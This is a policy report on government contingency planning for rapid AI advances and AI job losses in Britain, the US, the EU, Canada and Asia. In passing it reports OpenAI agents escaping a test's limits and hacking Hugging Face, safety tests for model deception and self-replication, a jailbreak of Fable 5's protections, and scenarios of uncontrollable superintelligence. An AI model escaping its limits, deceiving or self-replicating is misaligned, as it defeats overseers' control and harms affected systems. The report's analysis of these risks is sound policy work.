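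Ministers have acknowledged that AGI and superintelligence are possible but have been vague about what would follow. In a December 2025 answer, Narayan wrote that the development of such systems "must be taken seriously" and that Britain needs to be prepared for new risks. He added that the AI Security Institute's role is to build evidence so that the government can understand the risks. The answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

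Other answers have been similar. In January 2026 a member of the Lords asked for a timetable for the law on AGI and superintelligence that the government had promised. Westminster Brief records that the minister gave no date and described how existing regulators apply general principles in their own sectors. In February somebody asked how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan's reply in March began with experts' concerns and then turned to the institute's research.

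In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Tarassenko proposed a working group of experts to study the effects of rapid progress towards superintelligence, and Leong replied that the institute had recently run more than 30 tests of advanced models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. Lord Markham then asked whether the country's best minds were producing their own forecast so that Britain could shape what was coming. The government's first set of AI scenarios, published nine months earlier, would have been relevant, but Leong talked about spending on AI companies and skills instead.

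One exchange is weak evidence, and a minister can forget a document under questioning. But if the scenarios were central to the government's thinking, someone would probably have included them in his briefing.

The institute is an asset, and few governments can test advanced models themselves. But finding out what a system can do does not settle who may order a company to shut it down, or who pays the benefits bill if it replaces a million clerks. Parliament has begun to press the government on this. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough and what companies have to report after such an incident.

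The following month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. It also announced £165 million for a new laboratory, better surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. This money pays for a response to biological threats as well as research. No comparable fund was found for the unemployment in Transformation Economy or the runaway system in Take-Off.

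## Which other governments plan for rapid gains in AI capability?

Britain has described what might happen but left the response to others. The United States has forced a company to withdraw two powerful AI models, and the European Union has given itself the legal right to do the same, but neither designed that power around a scenario. Canada has scenarios with suggested responses, but nobody is in charge of carrying out the responses. The Asian strategies are mostly about getting people to use existing AI.

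None of the four closest candidates has all five parts of a contingency plan:

| Measure | Scenario | Trigger | Responsible body | Powers and money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, Section 1535 | Left to the committee | None | Pentagon committee | None of its own | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| US export controls of June 2026 | None published | None published | Commerce Department | Export law, a doubtful fit | None published |
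| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | None | Computing used in training | AI Office | Fines, withdrawal from the market | Periodic review of the whole Act |
| Canadian security workshop | Five | None | None | None | None |

### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance arriving together. Taken literally, that is a forecast of transformative AI. But the plan does not set AGI as a goal, and most of its measures, such as faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and fewer rules, are meant to win a race with China. A few would help if AI improved very suddenly. One assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, to test advanced models for national security risks. Another tells the Pentagon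 to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, specifically a war.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), written for RAND, credits the Action Plan with a wide range of short- and medium-term steps to preserve America's lead. But it argues that a strategy for AI technology is not a national strategy for a period in which AI changes the economy, the armed forces and the balance of power. It calls for a national strategy of this kind that covers AGI and superintelligence. The distinction is useful because a government could carry out every item in the Action Plan and win the AI race without having decided how to use its lead.

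The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a more practical criticism in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). The paper describes the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that has gaps in coverage and leaves unclear who has the authority to do what. CNAS wants CAISI to lead on AI risks across the government and officials to prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios so they can change policy quickly when one occurs. It also recommends regular exercises with companies.

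The CNAS paper's title is a response to Vice President JD Vance, who had warned in Paris that too much regulation would paralyse a promising technology. CNAS argues that a disaster would paralyse it, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did nuclear power. Waiting for firm evidence is also risky, because defences take time to build. This is probably the best argument for planning to present to an administration that dislikes rules, since most of CNAS's proposals would cost AI companies very little.

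After a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry staff at the Capitol in September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) similarly concluded that the US government has invested heavily in AI but "has yet to develop robust contingency plans" for future systems that bring systemic risks. The participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive, and some doubted that the term was useful. They agreed more readily on what to watch for: AI that automates research, works alone for long periods, or contributes meaningfully to military decisions. Any of these could serve as a trigger for such plans if someone set a numerical threshold for it.

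These are outsiders' judgements, and a classified plan could prove them wrong. But if such a plan existed in the spring of 2026, its influence is hard to see in what the government did next.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The U.S. Congress has been more direct about AGI than the White House. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The committee is to make policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.

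The deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officer of the Joint Chiefs lead the group jointly. The other members are the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials responsible for intelligence, research, purchasing and the budget. They must meet at least once every three months. Their tasks include forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and working out how commanders could override an AI system. They must also estimate the money and staff required and develop defences against an enemy's AI.

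Section 1535 is in effect an order to write a plan. It names a responsible body and requires the deputy secretary to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. It has no trigger and does not define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a definition from IBM. The missing definition could cause trouble later, because the advice from the 2024 wargames varied greatly with the definition people had in mind. The committee's remit is also military, so even an excellent report would change little for the Treasury and the Labor Department.

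The committee's name became vaguer as the legislation moved through Congress. It was the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025).

No public document seems to report that the Pentagon has set up the committee or that the committee has met. Six days after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described what the section requires but didn't mention whether it had been done. The committee may be working without publicity, and the report due in January should make that clear. The section expires on 31 December 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, the committee will disband at about the time the kind of AI it is meant to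 study arrives.

A draft amendment dated 16 June 2026 on the House website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Pentagon's chief AI officer a dedicated "AGI Preparedness Initiative". It is unclear whether the amendment survived. The Pentagon may also struggle to staff such work. By February 2026, the office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

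The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, the second of its kind, in which officers and company representatives looked for gaps in policy.

### The government's response to Mythos

In the spring and summer of 2026, the American government faced a small but real case of a sudden gain in AI capability. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and shared it with a limited number of technology, finance and security organisations so they could repair their systems first. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), major companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

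The White House had not agreed on how to respond. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that new models should have to prove their safety before release, "just like an FDA drug". By that evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes an administration "caught flat-footed by a capability jump". According to an essay in Just Security, Trump withdrew a draft executive order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American firms in their race with China.

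On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws, and it ruled out any mandatory licence for new models.

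A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public with extra protections. If these blocked a request, an older and weaker model answered it instead. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) recounts. The public lost access altogether, presumably because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

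The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that under the terms, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. The company was vague about what technical changes it had made.

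Evidently with Anthropic's experience in mind, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the limit. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

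### What improvising cost

The episode shows that a government can act fast without a plan. Only three days passed between release and withdrawal, and the administration got concessions from Anthropic within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

By 12 June, the government had known about Mythos for two months, and people had predicted this kind of danger long before. In November 2025, CNAS listed more autonomous cyber weapons among the threats in the same report that asked for contingency plans. So the usual excuse for not planning, that nobody could have foreseen the event, is weak here.

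The lack of an agreed threshold for acting did the most damage. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round the model's protections, and criticises the government for relying on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Without a threshold, Anthropic could not have known beforehand whether Fable 5 would pass, and nobody outside could judge whether the repairs were good enough. Nor could anyone rule out that the government was punishing a company it disliked rather than protecting the country, a reasonable suspicion given that the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since the winter. A published test would have helped officials who were acting honestly and constrained any who were not.

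The government's legal authority was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law probably does not fit the case. The government could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered them was part of a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025. An essay in Just Security notes that the June order cites no existing law that would support compulsory licensing, so courts would probably block an attempt to impose it. Anthropic negotiated, though a company with less to lose might have sued.

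Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published by AEI, called the response "vibe policymaking" and argued that American officials cannot reliably measure how dangerous a model is, have not settled how to respond, and lack an institution designed for either job. Hendrix (2026), whose politics are very different from Bailey's, reached much the same conclusion in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published the day after the withdrawal.

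The arguments for improvising are reasons to revise a threshold often, but they don't justify having none. A fixed threshold can be wrong, and companies may train their models to score just below it. Officials who write a detailed plan for a cyber model may also follow it too closely when the next danger is biological.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect ad hoc responses to work less well against future risks. In this case, the government was dealing with one American company that kept its model on its own servers, was willing to talk, and had given two months' notice. If a developer had published the model for download, nobody could have recalled it. Export controls also only stop a company from supplying a model to certain people, so they don't help if the danger comes from the company's own use of it. If AI capability rises rapidly, the most important system may be one that a company never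 sells but uses to build the next one.

### Washington since the summer

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) says that as of mid-October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the critique for the Center for American Progress, so the two sources are not independent.) The sharing question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on companies giving it models to test.

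The secret framework may well contain some of the missing parts. The June order provided for a government benchmark to measure how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity. The first Just Security essay praises the benchmark as a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but regrets that it is not binding. A benchmark with a cut-off score would provide what a trigger needs. If the cut-off stays secret, though, companies cannot prepare for it and Congress cannot check whether officials respected it.

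On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed on the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it a start.

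The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new era. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In November the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, though the department said its mission had not changed (Military AI, 2026, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*). Some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

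The change complicates planning because American officials no longer have a distinct word for AI far beyond human ability. The usual one now also covers mail-sorting software. Keyword counts will also become useless for measuring preparedness, because "super intelligence" will appear throughout federal documents from 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's main plan is the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. Its companion initiatives are InvestAI (a scheme to raise €200 billion), AI Factories (a network of publicly supported computing centres), and the Apply AI strategy for getting industry and public services to use the technology. In the Action Plan, the European Commission expects the next generation of models to move towards AGI and treats this as a reason to build very large computing centres in Europe. The Commission therefore presents AGI as something Europe should be able to make,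 and the plan has little on what should happen if somebody else makes it first.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75%. The report describes the existing plans as important steps, but under-resourced and split among Commission departments and member states that do not coordinate well. Defence and intelligence remain national responsibilities. Many European officials also depend on outsiders to tell them what the newest systems can do, which is a serious handicap if AI improves faster than expected.

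Commission President Ursula von der Leyen seems to expect major advances in AI soon, though the EU sets its main budget for seven years at a time. At a budget conference in 2025, she recalled that during the previous negotiations people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added: "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her timeline is shorter than that of Negele and colleagues, who are asking her to prepare and think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

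They propose that she commission an AGI Preparedness Report modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would have a leader with political weight, a strong team, a timeline of months rather than years, and a special session of the European Council to receive the result. The report would identify which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it has to control itself, how societies should prepare for shocks to employment and security, and what kind of international agreement Europe wants. It would also divide the work between Brussels and the national governments.

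It is unclear whether the Commission has taken up the idea. Negele and colleagues have a fair reason to ask for a report first, because Europe could waste a great deal of money on the wrong investment, and governments that disagree about the basic facts are unlikely to agree on a plan. But a year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, counted only about 11% of his recommendations as fully implemented. If AGI came at the early end of Negele and colleagues' range, a report followed by several years of negotiation would be too late.

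The EU's most useful preparation is in a law, the AI Act, rather than in a strategy. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises this, and the Commission can fine the company or require it to withdraw the model from the European market. The Act therefore sets out in advance a trigger, a responsible body and a legal power. The American government had nothing comparable in June 2026. The EU could not have used its powers that month either, because enforcement would begin only in August 2026, according to an essay in Just Security.

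The threshold is weak because it measures the computing that goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Negele and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. On that trend, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in one year would need about a ninth as many two years later, which would put it below the threshold. Officials can manage this problem if they pay attention, because the Commission can designate smaller models individually and can move the threshold. A harder problem to fix is that the Act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, so it largely doesn't cover a system that an American laboratory keeps for its own research.

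Europe has detailed scenarios, but they again come from a think tank. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes five, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid take-off driven by self-improving systems. In one version of the plateau scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model by December 2027. Uncensored copies spread online, and criminals use them for a wave of automated hacking. The EU gives its cybersecurity agency emergency powers only after these attacks, which is also when governments hastily ban the open publication of the largest models. This is a plausible guess about how governments behave, and a reader could take it as an argument for drafting the emergency powers now.

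### Canada's security scenarios

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

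The five scenarios for 2030 are based on three uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the leading edge. In the mildest, AI stalls near its present level and becomes easier to control. In the next, AI is much stronger but short of AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, several actors control rival systems and risk a very fast war. In another, a single actor controls the only system and could become a global tyrant. In the last, nobody controls the superintelligence.

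This set is harsher than the British one, in which only the Take-Off scenario has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. The organisers chose the futures to expose neglected risks and do not present them as forecasts, but they warn that AGI or superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. On the mild case, they say economies would probably change a great deal even if AI stopped improving in 2026, because people have barely begun to use existing AI.

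Unlike the British office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend a response to each future. If progress stalls, they recommend encouraging adoption and strengthening cyber defences. For the precarious middle case, they recommend managing the disruption and regulating jointly with other countries. For all three superintelligence futures, they recommend some form of international cooperation, up to an agreement that nobody builds such a system until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. That may be the right aim, but Canada cannot achieve it alone. If the United States and China refuse, they advise laying the foundations of an agreement that the two countries could join later. A Canadian minister would also need to know what to do at home in the meantime, using Canadian powers and money.

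The conclusions do not bind the Canadian government, and it is unclear whether it has used them. But the department closest to the prime minister spent a day with intelligence officials considering the possibility of uncontrollable superintelligence, and few governments have done this and allowed anyone to publish the result.

### China

China's central AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It aims to put AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. The targets are more than 70% penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan call for carrying out AI Plus in full.

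China's AI Plus plan assumes that AI will spread steadily through the economy. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting contrasted this with the American emphasis on breakthroughs, and cautioned against picturing a simple race to AGI between the two countries. The plan's headline targets measure adoption, so they would not capture a sudden jump in capability and would barely reflect a system that one laboratory used only for research.

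It is harder to say whether China's leaders also aim for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first would be a declaration of intent to pursue AGI, while the second might mean little more than chatbots. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. A contingency plan should cover all three, but it also needs specific thresholds and named officials, which this list does not include.

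### Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 put the prime minister at the head of an AI strategy headquarters, and the cabinet adopted a first basic plan that December. The government worries that Japanese companies and households use AI too little, and it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Because the prime minister leads it, the headquarters would be well placed to run an emergency response. But the Act has no penalties, so officials would have to rely mostly on advice and persuasion.

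South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. As in Europe, officials can measure whether a model meets the threshold, but capable models can fall below it as efficiency improves.

India's government mainly treats AI as a tool for development. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, provides about 104 billion rupees over five years for computing, data, home-grown models and training. In guidelines published in November 2025, officials decided against a separate AI law for now and proposed a group to coordinate policy across ministries. If AI improved suddenly, that group would have to rely on powers that Parliament wrote for other purposes, much as the Commerce Department did.

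Singapore's second national AI strategy dates from December 2023, and one of its best-known targets is 15,000 AI practitioners. Negele and colleagues list Singapore with Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the middle powers that are trying to keep their influence and their access to the best systems. Singapore's officials tend to respond to new technology with guidance instead of new strategies, and in January 2026 they published a framework for AI agents. A small government can probably revise guidance faster than the European Union can amend a law, but companies are also freer to ignore guidance.

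In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails it had been considering for high-risk AI and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding. Koundouri and colleagues counted keywords in the earlier guardrail proposals, so a count of the new plan might well rank Australia differently.

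## Do governments have plans for large job losses caused by AI?

Job losses should come more slowly than gains in AI capability, which gives governments some time to prepare. Britain and the United States have used that time mainly to study the labour market and train people to use AI. Britain's AI minister has promised a contingency plan for severe job losses, though the government does not appear to have published it. Members of Congress have drafted taxes and job programmes that would grow automatically as unemployment rises, but none of these proposals appears to have become law.

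Governments study the labour market and pay for courses as ordinary labour policy, in good years and bad. A contingency plan takes effect when job losses pass a stated level. For example, a law might double the length of unemployment benefit once unemployment has stayed above 7% for six months. Such a plan matters most if the losses come quickly, because a legislature can easily take a year to create a new benefit, and few people who lose a salary can wait that long.

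### Monitoring, retraining, income and ownership

Governments can monitor what AI does to jobs, retrain workers, support the incomes of people who lose their jobs, or change taxes and ownership so that the public gets a share of the profits. Britain and the United States have done a good deal of monitoring and retraining.

| Measure | Britain | United States, adopted | United States, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
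| Monitoring | AI Economics Institute | Research hub in the Labor Department | Quarterly reports of AI layoffs |
| Retraining | Free AI training for every adult | Federal retraining money, state grants | National transition fund, tax credit for employers |
| Income support | Ordinary benefits | Ordinary benefits, longer when unemployment is high and rising | 26 more weeks of benefit in New Jersey |
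| Tax or ownership | None found | None found | AI tax tied to unemployment, public stake in AI companies |

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Labor Department to set up the research hub, which is supposed to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. It also directed the department to use existing funds for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI. This is fairly close to a contingency measure, but the plan sets no level of job loss at which the retraining would expand and proposes no new funding.

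Some American states have also paid for training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, Utah offers grants to businesses that work with state agencies on AI career education, and Ohio created a grant for community colleges that teach AI.

India's national AI mission and Singapore's AI strategy include training too. Singapore has gone further by paying people who lose their jobs involuntarily. Since April 2025, its SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme has given them up to S$6,000 over six months if they earned less than a set amount. The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for retraining and job searches after large layoffs, usually of at least 200 workers, including layoffs due to automation. A member state has to apply each time and the fund has a fixed annual ceiling, so it suits a factory closure better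 than a loss of office jobs across the continent.

### Britain's promised contingency plan

In January 2026 the British government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit. According to Markson's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026), the unit would monitor AI's effects and advise on when new policies should start. This brief was promising because it covered when to act, but there was little evidence for deciding what should trigger a new policy. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published the same week, acknowledged that many of the questions that matter most for policy did not yet have clear answers.

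A month later, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that "we are planning for all possible outcomes", as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026) records. His example was the unit, which did research and monitoring.

In June the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the science ministry run jointly. Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist, chairs it. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and four AI companies have promised to collaborate. The institute will also model economic scenarios. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as "not a policy-setting body" and leaves decisions to departments. This division of labour is sensible as long as some department is preparing those decisions.

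In July, MPs on the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked ministers what their departments were preparing (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Justin Madders complained that little had emerged about the Future of Work Unit since a press release in January, and asked how many people worked there. Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had replaced it and offered to send the number in writing. Chris Bloore asked Kate Dearden, the minister for employment rights, what her department had done in case retraining falls short and people lose their jobs. She replied that the evidence on AI and employment was "quite inconclusive" and spoke about giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI, which would help people who still have a job. She did not describe any preparations for a large rise in unemployment.

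Narayan went further in September. At an event during the Labour Party's conference, he named a contingency plan for a severe shock to employment as one of his top priorities (Koopman, 2026, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*). The plan might change labour policy and the rules for employers. Narayan saw no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment, but thought the government had to take the possibility of an "unprecedented impact" seriously. His remarks are the closest any official British statement comes to an actual plan.

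The Department for Work and Pensions did not mention a contingency plan for large job losses when an MP asked about entry-level jobs in November. Its answer of 16 November, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), lists £23 million for the institute, AI training for young people and an ambition to train 10 million workers by 2030. The department sees "little evidence" that employers are replacing workers with AI. UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026) has a similar answer from 30 November. The MP had not asked about a contingency plan, so these answers don't prove that the department has no part in one. But the department, which would have to pay benefits to people who lost their jobs, was also not listed among those at the government's AI scenario workshops.

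The department can plan for another kind of AI emergency. On 27 November attackers using AI tools hit its computer systems. Three days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that officials had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action and taken services offline to protect people's data. Regular payments continued, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), but people could not make new claims on the website. In a wave of layoffs, the system would most need to handle new claims. A plan for mass unemployment should therefore probably include a way to register several hundred thousand people while the website is down.

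Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, wrote the same day in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, which it had not yet done. The document calls for the government to address AI throughout its ten-year plan and its next spending review.

### What it would cost if 5% of British employees lost their jobs

Suppose that AI takes the jobs of 5% of British employees within two years. In round numbers, Britain has 30 million employees, a worker with a salary of £35,000 pays £4,500 a year in income tax, and basic Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, is £5,000 a year.

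| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | 5% of 30 million | 1.5 million |
| Added benefits per year | 1.5 million × £5,000 | £7.5 billion |
| Lost income tax per year | 1.5 million × £4,500 | £6.75 billion |
| Total per year | £7.5 billion + £6.75 billion | £14.25 billion |

If half of these people found new jobs, as in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, and kept their old pay, the annual cost would fall to about £7 billion.

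The estimate could be too high or too low. Universal Credit is means-tested, so somebody with savings or a working partner may get little or nothing, while a parent who rents may get far more than £5,000. The estimate leaves out National Insurance (a second tax on wages) and the sales tax that people stop paying when they cut their spending. It also leaves out any extra tax on the profits of companies that automate, which would help Britain only if the profits stayed there.

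The speed of the job losses would be as hard to manage as the cost. The assumed loss of 1.5 million jobs in two years averages 750,000 a year, more than seven times the 101,000 fall in employees on British payrolls that Koopman reports for the latest year. Unemployment would rise from 4.9% to roughly 9% if nobody found new work.

Ministers have not given a budget for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, so an exact comparison is impossible. The £23 million for the AI Economics Institute is about one six-hundredth of the annual cost, but that money is for research, which is much cheaper than supporting people. The gain the government hopes for from its training programme is a better comparison. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee that if training made 10 million people 1% more productive, the economy would gain about £7.5 billion. Even then,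 the Treasury would collect only part of that gain in tax, enough to cover a fraction of the annual cost. A £3,000 course for each of the 1.5 million people would cost another £4.5 billion.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Economists disagree about whether AI has started to reduce employment among young people, but most see no large fall in total employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in the total number of workers.

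Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Young Canadians also had a harder time getting jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the decline in their hiring.

Views differ even within Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could bring unemployment at levels not seen since the Great Depression. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant effect on the American labour market so far, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two claims are compatible, since Amodei is talking about the future.

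The findings on young workers also conflict less than they seem to, because a company that wants fewer junior staff can stop recruiting and let people leave without making anyone redundant. Hiring then falls first, and total employment falls more slowly. Narayan told the July hearing that British data showed no net job loss and no systematic pattern by age, sex or region. But by September he was warning that the figures might miss part of the effect, because a technology company had told him it was recruiting fewer people after automating some tasks. If this is common, a government that waits for the unemployment rate to rise will act late.

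He also gave the July hearing two reasons to worry. In 2023 the AI industry took about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue, and it now takes less than two days. The range of tasks that AI could in theory do has also grown from writing to include coding and data analysis. Based on their tasks, well-paid office jobs and jobs in which many women work look the most exposed. This is evidence about what AI might do, and exposed workers may keep their jobs if AI makes them more useful.

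### Waiting for better evidence, or legislating now

Mixed evidence is a reasonable argument for caution about spending. A government that guesses wrong might retrain a hundred thousand bookkeepers as programmers just before AI takes over most programming. In July 2026, experts told a Senate subcommittee that AI's biggest effect might be to change the tasks people do at work rather than to cause mass unemployment, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. At the hearing, Banks and John Hickenlooper argued for a bill to improve federal data on AI and work. In the 1960s, Congress also chose to study the problem first, and set up a commission on automation.

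Other economists think waiting is more dangerous. Wilson (2026) quotes their July 2026 statement in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*: "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation". The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an American think tank, similarly argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today.

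A trigger avoids much of this disagreement, since legislators can agree on the response now and spend the money only if the losses come. Somebody who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely should expect a well-designed trigger to cost very little. The remaining objections are that a crude trigger could go off in an ordinary recession, and that a response designed in 2026 might be poorly suited to the job losses of 2030. Both are reasons to review the law regularly, but neither seems strong enough to justify having no trigger.

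### The first American bills: counting and training

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, identifies six bills introduced in the US Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effects on the labour market. The bills focus on collecting data and supporting training. According to the paper, pilots, grants and tax credits might not grow fast enough if AI affects jobs faster than earlier technologies did. It recommends labour policies that expand as job losses grow, better unemployment insurance, and planning for scenarios in which AI drastically changes the labour market.

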